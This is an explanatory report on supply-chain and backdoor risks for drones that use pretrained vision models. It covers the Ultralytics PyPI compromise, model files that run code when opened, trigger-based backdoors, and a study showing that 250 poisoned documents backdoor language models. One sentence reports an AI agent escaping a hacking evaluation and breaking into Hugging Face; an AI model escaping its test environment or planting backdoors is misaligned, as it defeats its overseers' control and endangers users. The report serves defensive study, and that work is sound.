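# Security of drones and other safety-critical systems built on pretrained deep-learning models

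## How a drone comes to rely on a network that someone else trained

A drone, or uncrewed aerial vehicle, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Many newer drones carry a camera and a small computer running a neural network, a program that labels what is in an image, such as a road or a parked car. The labels depend on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training. In a simple network, each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds a constant, applies a fixed non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer (Jagannath, Jagannath and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems*). Training adjusts the weights until the final output matches the right answers on a large set of examples.

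Many drone makers do only the last part of that training themselves. They download a pretrained model, a network that someone else has already trained on a large general data set and offers for reuse. They mostly want its backbone, the part that turns an image into features such as edges, textures and shapes. They add a smaller part on top of the backbone to produce the answers they need. Then they fine-tune the whole network, which means training it on a smaller data set of their own.

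Building on a pretrained network saves money and usually makes the drone's network more accurate. It also makes a safety-critical system, one whose failure can hurt people, depend on a component whose training the system's builder did not observe. Someone may have tampered with that component before it reached the drone, or it may fail without any tampering. Either way, the maker, the buyer and the aviation authority need some reason to believe the aircraft is fit to fly.

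### From camera image to landing

A delivery drone may have to pick its own landing spot. *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (Banerjee and Faieghi, 2026) describes a research system that closely matches this case. The system uses OneFormer, a network with a Swin-L backbone. Banerjee and Faieghi started with weights already trained on Cityscapes, a data set of street scenes photographed from cars, then fine-tuned the network on computer-generated aerial views of invented cities.

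In use, the network gives every pixel of the camera image a class, such as walkway, grass, road, building or vehicle. Ordinary code then marks walkways and grass as safe, marks vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles as unsafe, and adds a 20-pixel buffer around each unsafe object. A road is usable only if no buffer touches it, so one car rules out the whole connected stretch. For every pixel still allowed, the code computes the distance to the nearest forbidden pixel. The pixel with the greatest distance is the centre of the largest circle that fits on safe ground. If the circle's radius is at least the size of the drone plus a margin, the code accepts the spot and sends the flight controller, the computer that steers the aircraft, a vector from the centre of the image to the target. If not, it tries the next largest region.

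This geometry depends on the pixel labels. When Banerjee and Faieghi tested the network on real drone photographs from a public data set, it labelled 97.99% of building pixels correctly, but only about 62% of the pixels it labelled as road were road. They expect the buffers to make up for the road errors, but a buffer forms only around something the network has already labelled as unsafe, so a hazard mislabelled as road gets none. The landing rules also list pedestrians as a hazard, yet none of the benchmark's seven classes is for people. Other landing systems commonly label people, according to *ViVa-SAFELAND* (2025). On video from a DJI Mavic, a common consumer drone, the chosen spot fell on open grass in 94% of test frames. That is encouraging for a prototype but far from enough to justify flying over a neighbourhood.

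The error most likely to injure someone is classifying unsafe ground as safe, because the drone then descends onto a person or into traffic. Missing a thin obstacle is nearly as bad, since hitting it can break a propeller and drop the drone on whatever is below. Rejecting a safe lawn wastes time and battery power, and becomes dangerous only when the battery runs low. A Matternet M2, a delivery drone that weighs up to 13.2 kg at take-off, crashed in Switzerland about 50 metres from kindergarten children who noticed no warning signal, according to the Swiss Transportation Investigation Safety Board's *Final Report SUI-9903*. That crash had nothing to do with vision, but a vision error could also bring down a drone of that weight.

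Commercial drones already make this kind of choice. Amazon's drones normally release parcels from a hover about 13 feet up. If weather or a fault cuts a flight short, the drone scans the ground with cameras and radar and, Amazon says, can make the landing decision itself. In 2020 Jagannath and colleagues thought drones that could manage without an operator were far from safe deployment. By November 2026 Amazon was making nearly 6,000 drone flights a day, according to a figure it gave after a crash in Michigan. One of its drones had left a parcel beneath a fibre-optic cable, hit the cable on the way up and come down on a garage, as reported in Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Nobody was hurt. Two US agencies are investigating, and it is too early to say whether the drone's perception was at fault.

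### Why makers start from someone else's model

Drone developers use networks that someone else trained mainly because aerial images are scarce. Banerjee and Faieghi note that labelling a single aerial image pixel by pixel can take about two hours, and that flight rules limit where anyone may collect images. *A multi-scale supervised contrastive framework for cross-domain soybean disease classification* describes the same problem in crop science, where photographing a leaf takes only a smartphone and access to a field, but aerial images require special equipment, flight permission and a coordinated campaign. Street-level photographs are plentiful. A backbone trained on Cityscapes, a set of street-level images, already produces useful features for cars and kerbs, so fine-tuning only has to adapt them to the view from the air. A network trained from scratch on a small data set tends to memorise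 its examples and do badly on new ones.

Cost is the other reason to use a network that someone else trained. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian engineers increasingly using open-source software and existing vision models because these are fast and cheap, which suits drones that are not expected to return.

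There seems to be no count of drones that fly with a downloaded model, and the evidence is piecemeal. The strongest comes from Ukraine. Breaking Defense (2025), drawing on the same research, reported that most of the algorithms that guide Ukrainian drones through the final approach derive from free open-source models, which engineers then retrain on classified battle footage. But AI-enhanced drones are a small fraction of Ukraine's total. It began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, a year in which it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds.

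Suppliers of civilian drone technology make it easy to reuse existing networks. ModalAI's *Deep Learning on VOXL 2’s GPU and NPU*, the manual for a widely sold type of onboard drone computer, recommends starting with two preinstalled networks, both from the YOLO family of public object detectors. The drone vision software that Intel documents in 2026 uses another YOLO model, unmodified. In an April 2025 forum thread titled *AI recognition*, a support agent at the Chinese drone maker DJI advised a developer who wanted to recognise animals to train a model using YOLOv8. Researchers who work on landing also reuse existing networks, and *VisLanding* (2025) lists earlier systems built on YOLO and on SegFormer, another general-purpose network.

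This evidence shows more about which networks are available and which ones engineers choose than about which ones run on drones in service. For example, Amazon's *A drone program taking flight* describes the algorithms that detect moving objects as proprietary, which leaves open whether any of them began as a public backbone.

### From download to aircraft

A model supply chain connects the original trainer to the flying drone. It consists of everyone and everything a model passes through before use, including data, trainers, hosting sites, software packages and conversion tools. The maker of the landing drone deals with this chain in six steps.

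Intel's *AI Model*, a page of setup instructions, includes a single command that downloads the weights from Ultralytics, the company behind recent YOLO versions, installs the software packages they need and converts the result. By then, many people have had a chance to alter the model, including those who gathered the training images, ran the training, control the account that hosts the file or maintain the packages. The drone's maker often does not know who they are. In one breakdown from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of download history on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, users with no affiliation account for 38.7% of downloads, compared with 27.5% for the United States.

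A maker can check that the file is the one the publisher posted by comparing a short code computed from its contents. This check doesn't provide provenance, a verifiable record of where the model came from and what people did to it. The file contains weights but no training images, and nobody can reliably tell from the weights whether someone poisoned the training, that is, altered the data or a model used in it so that the result would misbehave. The download page may also omit earlier training. Swin backbones, for example, are usually trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of web photographs, before anyone trains them on street scenes.

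A drone maker who fine-tunes a pretrained network has more control, but the aerial images or their labels may come from a contractor who could insert bad examples. Fine-tuning also adjusts the inherited weights without erasing them, and the maker cannot tell which inherited behaviour remains.

The standard way to test a model is to measure its errors on data kept apart from the training data (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*). An insider could tamper with the test data or swap the model after the test. Even without tampering or a swap, the test covers only the kinds of image that somebody thought to include.

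A drone's computer is small, so engineers convert the model to another file format and often quantise it, meaning that they store its numbers less precisely. ModalAI's route for YOLO models passes through three formats, and whoever maintains each conversion tool could change the result. Conversion can also fail by accident. Intel holds the Ultralytics package at one version because newer releases changed a calculation, and the converted model would no longer compile for two of the three kinds of processor it supports. For DJI's aircraft, developers upload their model to DJI's platform, which quantises it, packages it for aircraft with particular serial numbers and distributes it. DJI says in *Intelligent Computing Platform* that it takes no part in training and keeps no model data, but developers have to take the conversion itself largely on trust.

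Installing a network on ModalAI's computer means copying a file, editing a configuration and restarting a service, with no change to the code. This is easy for the drone's maker, but also for anyone else who gets access to the computer. One setting controls how the software scales pixel values before the network receives them, and ModalAI warns that a wrong value reduces accuracy without producing an error message.

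**Update.** Each new version goes through the earlier steps again, and whoever controls the update channel can send software to the whole fleet. Even a well-meant update can mean that earlier test results no longer hold. In December 2024, two Amazon drones on test flights cut power to their propellers at 217 and 183 feet because faulty readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, indicated that they had landed. A software update had made the sensors easier for rain to confuse, according to investigators' documents described in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The fault was in the lidar readings, not in a downloaded vision network, but a new vision model reaches the aircraft through the same update channel.

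### Why the usual software evidence does not carry over

Aviation has a mature method for deciding whether to trust software. The general term for this is assurance, the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe and secure. Engineers write down each requirement, trace it to the lines of code that implement it, and test until they have exercised the program's whole structure. Half of the landing drone's software suits this method well. For example, the rule that a site must be at least as wide as the drone corresponds to a comparison in the code that a reviewer can find.

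No single line of code enforces the requirement that the system must never label a person as walkway. Millions of weights jointly determine the label, and no one can read off what any one of them contributes. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the usual measure of test coverage also loses its meaning, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image can yield 100% coverage. They also say that a trained network is neither random nor unpredictable, since similar inputs get similar outputs. But its behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from written rules that an auditor could check.

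If a network's behaviour comes from its data and training, the evidence that it behaves as required has to come from there too. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, calls this evidence learning assurance. Producing it is laborious even for a maker that trained everything in-house. A maker that downloaded the backbone may have no access to the training records, because they may never have existed or may be held by someone it doesn't know.

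### Four causes of a bad landing

If the drone comes down in the wrong place, at least four things could have gone wrong with its vision, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

The simplest failure is an error outside the operational design domain, the stated conditions of weather, light, height and terrain in which a learned component is meant to work. Banerjee and Faieghi's network sometimes confused buildings with dark walkways in deep shadow. A drone specified for open daylight could therefore mistake a shaded roof for pavement and aim for it when flying between tall buildings late in the afternoon. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026) reports similar problems with an off-the-shelf network on unfamiliar imagery, and its remedy is to check the network's labels against map data.

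An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, without tampering with the model itself. For example, an attacker could lay a printed sheet next to a parked car, with a pattern designed to make the network label the car as pavement.

With a backdoor, the tampering happens earlier, when someone in the supply chain trains the network to label everything around a certain painted symbol as safe. The symbol is the trigger, the pattern that activates the hidden behaviour. The drone lands correctly when the symbol is absent, as it is in tests, but if the symbol appears on a road, the network labels the road around it as safe to land on.

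The shadow is a safety problem, in the engineering sense, while the sheet and the symbol are security problems. Safety work assumes no attacker. Engineers estimate how often the drone will meet deep shadow on its routes and how often the network errs when it does, and the risk may be acceptable if the product of the two is low enough. In security, an attacker chooses the conditions. An error that would occur by chance once in a million landings is still a concern if someone can cause it on a landing of their choice. For the same reason, a good average score on test images is little evidence that the network will handle the sheet or the symbol correctly.

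A downloaded model can also come with malicious code, which is a more familiar kind of security problem. The code runs when an engineer installs the package or, with some model formats, opens the file. It might steal passwords from the maker's computers or, once aboard the drone, replace the landing coordinates after the network has labelled the scene correctly. Testing the network's accuracy will not find the code, because the network itself may be flawless. Software scanners can find it, but they cannot detect a backdoor, which consists only of weights. In December 2024 attackers got malicious code into Ultralytics' own package, through which many developers obtain their YOLO models.

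## The compromised Ultralytics packages of December 2024

Ultralytics distributes its YOLO detectors in a Python package, a bundle of code that developers install with one command from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish software. By late 2024, the package had been downloaded almost 60 million times. Between December 4 and 7, 2024, an attacker published four releases containing hidden code on PyPI. The code mostly mined cryptocurrency, but it could have done much more harm. Investigators reconstructed nearly every step of the attack, which makes it a good case for examining which protections would have helped a drone maker.

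### A hijacked build, then a stolen token

Ultralytics kept its source code on GitHub and used GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts automatically, to build and publish each release. One script ran whenever an outsider proposed a change. It had access to the project's passwords and pasted the name of the outsider's branch (their working copy of the code) into a command line, so any command in the name would run. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this flaw on August 14, 2024. Ultralytics fixed it the same day but accidentally reintroduced it ten days later, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

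On December 4 a GitHub user called openimbot proposed two changes with commands in their branch names. According to Woodruff (2025), in *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor*, the attacker obtained credentials for the repository, an automated account that helped run the project, the build cache and PyPI. The attacker planted altered files in the cache, where GitHub stores components so that builds run faster. The normal release script picked up these files, and the finished package contained a cryptocurrency miner. The miner was never in the public source code, so a reviewer who read every line of it would have missed the miner.

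| Release | Published (UTC) | Time on PyPI | Route | What the hidden code did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | Dec 4, 20:51 | 12 h 24 min | Hijacked build | Downloaded and ran a miner when a program created a YOLO model |
| 8.3.42 | Dec 5, 12:47 | 1 h | Hijacked build | The same |
| 8.3.45 | Dec 7, 01:41 | 8 h 27 min | Stolen token | Sent the computer's settings and a list of files to the attacker as soon as a program loaded the package |
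| 8.3.46 | Dec 7, 02:27 | 7 h 42 min | Stolen token | Downloaded and ran a miner on Linux as soon as a program loaded the package |

Ultralytics intended 8.3.42 as the fix. But according to ReversingLabs, a software security firm, its developers had not found the source of the problem, and the build produced the same malicious code again. A clean version, 8.3.43, followed that day. About 36 hours later, the attacker used the stolen PyPI token to upload two more releases directly. Ultralytics had already moved to trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts a short-lived credential issued to the build itself, but had not cancelled the old token. It eventually published 8.3.47 by hand to avoid the compromised build steps, according to Snyk's *Malicious Embedded Code Affecting ultralytics package*.

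### How people noticed, and what the records showed

The malicious code was noticed because mining runs a processor at full capacity and slows the computer, which code that quietly copied files would not have done. Google Colab, a service for running Python on Google's computers, began blocking accounts for mining, and the first complaint appeared less than three hours after 8.3.41 was released. The next morning, a user who had compared the package on PyPI with the source on GitHub reported that they did not match, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. The release stayed up for almost four more hours. Woodruff thinks everyone was very lucky that the attacker chose something so easy to notice.

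Public records then let investigators distinguish the two routes. When a project uses trusted publishing, PyPI can store an attestation with each file. This signed statement links the file to the build script and source code version it came from, and a public log keeps a copy. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* explains that the releases of December 4 and 5 had attestations from Ultralytics' own build. The malicious code must therefore have been in the repository or entered during the build, and investigators traced it to the cache. The releases of December 7 had no attestations and matched no activity in the repository, which pointed to a stolen token. The attacker had deleted the files used in the break-in, but GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* describes how the company recovered one, a copy of a demonstration that Khan had published, from its own archive of GitHub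 activity.

Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, called the attack sophisticated and said it had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that Woodruff, whose company helped build that system, replied that nothing had been bypassed. The build had produced valid attestations, and PyPI had verified them correctly. Woodruff's account fits the records better. It is also more worrying for anyone who relies on signing, because the system worked as designed and still didn't stop the miner.

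Nobody knows how many computers ran the code. The best evidence comes from version 8.3.45, which sent its data to two web addresses that kept only the first 100 messages each. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, read the messages that remained. The first arrived 51 seconds after the release. Of 196 messages, 94 came from GitHub Actions and 91 from Docker containers, self-contained software environments that servers often start automatically. The earliest victims were therefore mostly machines that fetched the newest version automatically, but the messages cover only the first two or three minutes and are weak evidence about the following eight hours.

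Schulz and colleagues also looked into reports that someone had tampered with Ultralytics' models. Scanners on Hugging Face had flagged several models as malicious, but these were false alarms set off by an ordinary Python function. The attacker had changed only code, not model weights.

### What the attacker could have reached at a drone maker

No drone is known to have run any of the four releases. The miner would probably have failed on many drones anyway. On Linux, the miner in 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 started only on Intel-type processors, whereas many small onboard computers, including ModalAI's, use ARM processors. The miner in 8.3.45 had no such restriction.

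The workstation where engineers train the network is a more likely target. If an engineer at the delivery drone's maker had installed version 8.3.41 on December 5 to fine-tune the landing network, the hidden code would have run with the engineer's permissions. With a different payload, the same break-in could have let the attacker change the labels on the aerial images, replace the finished weights or alter the test set so that the replacement weights passed. The settings that version 8.3.45 collected often include passwords for cloud storage, and one of those might give access to the storage from which the whole fleet downloads its updates.

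A maker that pins the Ultralytics package to an older version would not have received any of the malicious releases. Intel does this because of a conversion problem.

Similar attacks have since become more common. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) lists ten incidents between November 2024 and May 2026. Six of them put malicious packages on PyPI, and five of those six occurred between March and May 2026. One of the packages was lightning, which many engineers use to train neural networks. In another case, a malicious release of elementary-data appeared ten minutes after a stranger posted a comment on GitHub. The attack on the mistralai and guardrails-ai packages in May 2026 began almost exactly as the Ultralytics one had, with a poisoned cache. A scan of published build scripts found 1,348 projects with the combination of weaknesses this attack requires, though some may have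 protections the scan could not detect. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) blames GitHub's default settings. GitHub has announced fixes, but projects have to opt in, and those most at risk are the least likely to do so.

### Model files that run code when opened

A model file can carry code too. YOLO and much other vision work use the PyTorch framework. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, it saves models by default with pickle, Python's usual way of storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Opening the file can therefore run a program before the network processes any images.

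Bandit's *B614*, a page from the manual of a tool that checks Python code for security mistakes, recommends two safer options. PyTorch's weights-only mode loads the numbers and blocks arbitrary objects, while safetensors is a file format designed to hold numbers without any instructions. Weights-only mode has been PyTorch's default since version 2.6, but files that contain Ultralytics' own object types fail to load in it, and a quick fix is to switch it off. The mode has also had flaws. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, an advisory from April 2025, describes a way to run code in spite of it. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes another, fixed in PyTorch 2.10.0, in which a crafted file corrupts the computer's memory.

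Attackers do use model files this way. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports on models found in early 2025 that gave attackers remote control of the computer that opened them. ReversingLabs, which discovered the models, said that their pickle files were broken and that Hugging Face's scanner could not read broken files properly. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, describes weights files that ran commands and read sensitive files when loaded. The site had marked them as unsafe, but anyone could still download them.

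Safetensors does not protect users from malicious code that ships alongside the weights. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a copycat of an OpenAI model that reached the top of the site's trending list in May, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though someone had almost certainly inflated that number. Its instructions asked users to run a loading script, which installed password-stealing software on Windows. The function that fetched the malware was named as if it verified a checksum. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security firm JFrog found a model whose configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code. If users had allowed remote code, that code ran before any weights were read. The same account then posted a model with no weights,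 and Hugging Face showed no warning.

It is hard to say how common such models are. The firm Protect AI scanned more than four million models and found roughly 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). Some of those will be false alarms like the ones for Ultralytics' models. A scan of 3.27 million repositories in November 2026 found five malicious language models, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), but it reported on only one file format. An engineer who downloads a well-known vision backbone probably won't run into malware by chance, but this offers little reassurance to a company that someone has deliberately targeted.

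### A familiar name with a new owner

Developers' scripts usually request a Hugging Face model by its author's name and the model's name. If the author deletes the account, anyone can register the author's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry offered several Hugging Face models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. For each platform, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. Both platforms deployed the uploaded models, which gave Saraf and Balassiano access to the environments the models ran in. Google now checks daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist.

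A change of ownership is harder to spot. When an author moves a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so existing scripts keep working. If the author then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and the same scripts fetch the stranger's model without an error message. Suppose the landing drone's backbone came from a start-up, and this happened after a larger company bought it. The next time the engineers rebuilt their network, they might fine-tune the stranger's weights, and a malware scanner might find nothing wrong with them.

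The hosting site is also a target. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent used a malicious data set to break into Hugging Face's internal systems, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Elastic, a security software company, later linked the break-in to an OpenAI hacking evaluation that had escaped its test environment. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models. An intruder who could alter them might also be able to change the download pages and any checksums shown there.

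### What each remedy proves

A matching checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows only that two files are, for practical purposes, identical. A checksum of 8.3.41 taken from PyPI would have matched the malicious file. Checksums are useful to a maker that recorded one from a copy it had reason to trust. For example, a build set to accept only 8.3.40, with its recorded checksum, would have rejected all four bad releases. PyPI recommends this for packages, and OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* passes on similar advice for models, which is to fix the exact version and keep a copy somewhere trusted.

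A publisher can link a model to its identity by signing the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. If the maker knew which key to expect, this would expose a hijacked name, because the new owner would not have the old owner's key. The maker has to check the signature before opening the file, since opening it may run code. Thistle's *Roboflow PyTorch* documents a commercial tool that does this for YOLO weights. But a thief with the key can sign anything, and an automatic signing step at the end of Ultralytics' build would have signed the miner along with the rest of the package.

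A build attestation proves that a particular build script produced a file from a particular version of the source. If every developer's installer had required one in December 2024, it would have rejected versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. According to Gooding, only about 9% of the 360 most downloaded packages offered attestations for their latest release at the time. Wider use would not have stopped the mistralai attack, in which the attacker's code ran inside the genuine publishing job and took the job's credential from memory. An attestation for a model could record that a stated training script and data set produced its weights. That would be good evidence that the weights were not swapped after training, but it would not show whether the data were clean.

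An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model, such as the backbone, data sets, training code and software packages, each with its version. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software inventories, both have fields for models and data. The inventory contains only what its author chose to declare. If the backbone's publisher never disclosed an earlier round of training, the drone maker's inventory will omit it too. An inventory is mainly useful for finding affected models quickly. On the morning of December 5, a maker with a good inventory could have looked up which of its networks had been trained with Ultralytics 8.3.41. The maker would still have needed accurate warnings about which versions were compromised. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) also lists 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 as affected, although Schulz and colleagues found no malicious payload in them.

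### A valid signature on a backdoored model

Suppose a university laboratory trains the landing drone's backbone partly on labelled images from a contractor, who has altered them to plant the painted-symbol backdoor described earlier. The laboratory doesn't know this. It saves the weights as safetensors, lists the contractor's data in the bill of materials, publishes an attestation and signs the file.

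The drone maker runs every check, and all of them correctly pass, because the file came from the laboratory, nobody has changed it since, and the stated script produced it from the stated data. The maker fine-tunes the network, signs its own version and sends it to the fleet, where each drone verifies the maker's signature before loading the weights. If the hidden behaviour has survived the fine-tuning, a drone may still land on a road where someone has painted the symbol.

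A signature is evidence of a network's origin and integrity, but not of how it labels a road, because the laboratory would have signed a clean network and a backdoored one in the same way. Khan, quoted by Gooding, warned against trusting something simply because it "checks a box", and a maker that skips other tests because the signature is valid would be making that mistake. Once somebody discovers the symbol, the paperwork lets the maker find out which aircraft carry the affected weights, ground them, and ask the laboratory where the images came from.

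## A landing-pad classifier with a hidden trigger

The contractor's painted symbol is an invented example, but Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, planted a similar trigger in a network that recognises landing pads. Their study is small and omits a good deal, but it is useful because they built their network as many drone makers do, by fine-tuning a downloaded one.

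The team flew a custom-built aircraft over several landing pads, filmed them, and extracted more than 5,000 still images with different light, angles and obstacles. They used 60% of the images for training, 20% to check progress during training and 20% for the final test. They inserted a small chessboard pattern into 30% of the training images, or roughly 900, and gave each of these a wrong label. They made chessboards in three sizes and chose the smallest, 5 by 5, because it fooled the network and was hard to notice.

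The downloaded part was VGG16, an older general-purpose image network pretrained on ImageNet. Ahmari and colleagues removed its top layer and added their own. For the first 120 passes through the data they kept VGG16's weights fixed and trained only the new layers. For another 120 passes they also adjusted the last four layers of VGG16, in smaller steps. The finished network labelled 96.4% of clean images correctly, but only 73.3% of images with the trigger. (The abstract names a different network, DroNet, as the one under test, but the method section describes VGG16.)

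### How one network learns two behaviours

Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers match the labels. About 2,100 of the training images had correct labels, and about 900 showed similar pads with a chessboard and had wrong labels. A rule based on the pads alone can't fit both groups, but one that also depends on the chessboard can. The chessboard is easy to learn because it has sharp edges, looks much the same each time and always comes with a wrong label.

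A toy version with two features shows why the clean answers survive. Suppose the network computes

score = 4 × (pad present) − 9 × (chessboard present)

and answers "safe pad" when the score is above zero. A clean pad scores 4 and a pad with the chessboard scores −5. On every clean image the second term is zero, whatever its weight, so training can make that weight as large as it likes without changing a single clean answer. Real networks have many more terms, and their features overlap. But Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, derive a similar result for object detectors: if the features of the trigger are unrelated to those of clean images, a backdoor leaves clean predictions roughly unchanged.

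Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested almost the same case as this toy example. One of their classifiers, logistic regression, adds up weighted pixel values much as the formula above adds up features. They trained it on 8,000 small images of handwritten digits, after putting a white square in the corner of 5% of them and relabelling those as zero. Accuracy on clean test images barely changed, from 90.05% to 90.10%, but the classifier labelled 98.6% of other digits as zero when they had the square. When they instead gave 5% of the images random wrong labels, accuracy fell to 87.65%. Random labels do more visible damage because they pull the weights in conflicting directions, unlike wrong labels that always come with the same square. Digits are about the easiest case for an attacker because the corner of the image is normally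 empty.

If none of the test images happens to contain the attacker's pattern, the chessboard term is zero throughout an ordinary accuracy test, and the test measures only the network's normal behaviour. Adding thousands more images of the same kind doesn't change this. A maker who tested this landing-pad network in the usual way would have recorded 96.4% accuracy and probably been satisfied.

Even that figure may be too favourable. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, and Ahmari and colleagues do not say whether they kept frames from the same flight together when they split the data into training and test sets. They also describe rotating, flipping and recolouring images before the split, so altered copies of one frame could have ended up in both sets.

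### Why an accuracy drop is not an attack success rate

The fall from 96.4% to 73.3% is hard to interpret as a measure of how well the attack works. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues give the standard definitions in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that get the correct label. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that get the label the attacker wants, normally excluding images for which that label is correct.

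Suppose an attacker wants the delivery drone to treat unsafe ground as safe, and someone tests the network on 1,000 images containing the trigger. At 73.3% accuracy, the network misclassifies 267 of them. The attacker's success depends on how many of the images showed unsafe ground and how many of those the network classified as safe.

| Triggered test images | Unsafe ground labelled safe | Safe ground labelled unsafe | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
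|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 safe, 500 unsafe | 267 | 0 | 73.3% | 53.4% |
| 500 safe, 500 unsafe | 0 | 267 | 73.3% | 0% |
| 733 safe, 267 unsafe | 267 | 0 | 73.3% | 100% |

The same accuracy is therefore consistent with an attack that never works or one that always does. Ahmari and colleagues report no attack success rate and do not break down the errors. Their one example of a wrong label is a safe landing zone marked as unsafe. This less dangerous kind of error would make a drone refuse a good pad.

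The published details don't show how often the attack worked. If every image in the triggered set carried the chessboard, and any wrong label counts as a success, it worked at most 26.7% of the time, which would be surprisingly weak for a backdoor trained with 900 examples. But if only about a quarter of the test images carried the chessboard and all of those fooled the network, the accuracy would be nearly the same.

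The study also has no control network fine-tuned only on clean images and tested with the same chessboards. An unfamiliar pattern in the middle of a landing pad might also cause errors in a network without a backdoor. If the control had dropped to 90%, for example, ordinary fragility would explain part of the fall and the backdoor only the rest.

This confusion has affected other work. Dunnett and colleagues re-examined an earlier attack meant to make objects vanish from a detector's output. Its inventors had measured success by the fall in mean average precision, a score out of 100 that combines finding objects, placing boxes around them and naming them correctly. With a detector called FCOS, the score fell from 37.6 on clean images to 4.9 on triggered ones, but only 29% of the triggered objects had vanished. The backdoored detectors often drew duplicate or phantom boxes near the objects,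 and these errors lowered the score.

### Where the poison came in, and how much it took

In the landing-pad study, the fine-tuning data was tampered with but the pretrained VGG16 model was clean. The experiment is therefore evidence about the risk from a dishonest image contractor or an insider, and provides little evidence about the risk of downloading a pretrained model. It does show that downloading a clean model doesn't protect the classifier if the aerial images used to fine-tune it have been tampered with.

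A maker has a better chance of catching this kind of attack, because it has the training images. With 30% of them altered, a random sample of 20 would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one altered image, which a careful reviewer could spot by its wrong label. But an attacker may need to alter far fewer. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor in YOLOv3, an older YOLO model, that is triggered by a person holding an umbrella overhead. Its success rate levelled off once about 0.9% of the training images were poisoned. At that rate, a sample of 20 would contain no poisoned image 83% of the time, and even if it did contain one, the umbrella would not look suspicious.

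For language models, the share of poisoned data may hardly matter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Their training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 taught models of every size to produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones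 the attack needed.

Even in language models, a backdoor can take more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion weights. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Anthropic says in its own summary of the 250-document work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

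The figure may not hold for a drone's vision network. A poisoned document contained 400 to 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model was trained to predict each one, whereas a training image for a landing-pad classifier has a single label. The trigger phrase was identical every time, while a pattern on the ground changes size, angle and brightness in the camera's view. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is also easier than teaching a network to overlook one car while still finding the others.

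The vision experiments don't show whether the number of poisoned images or their share of the data matters, either. Khan and Abusager, for example, poisoned 5%, 10% and 20% of a data set of fixed size, so the number and the share rose together. And in a fine-tuning set of 3,000 aerial images, 250 poisoned ones would be a sizable share, about 8%. Still, the language-model results give a drone maker good reason not to assume that adding many clean images will make a contractor's poisoned ones harmless.

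### From still images to a moving aircraft

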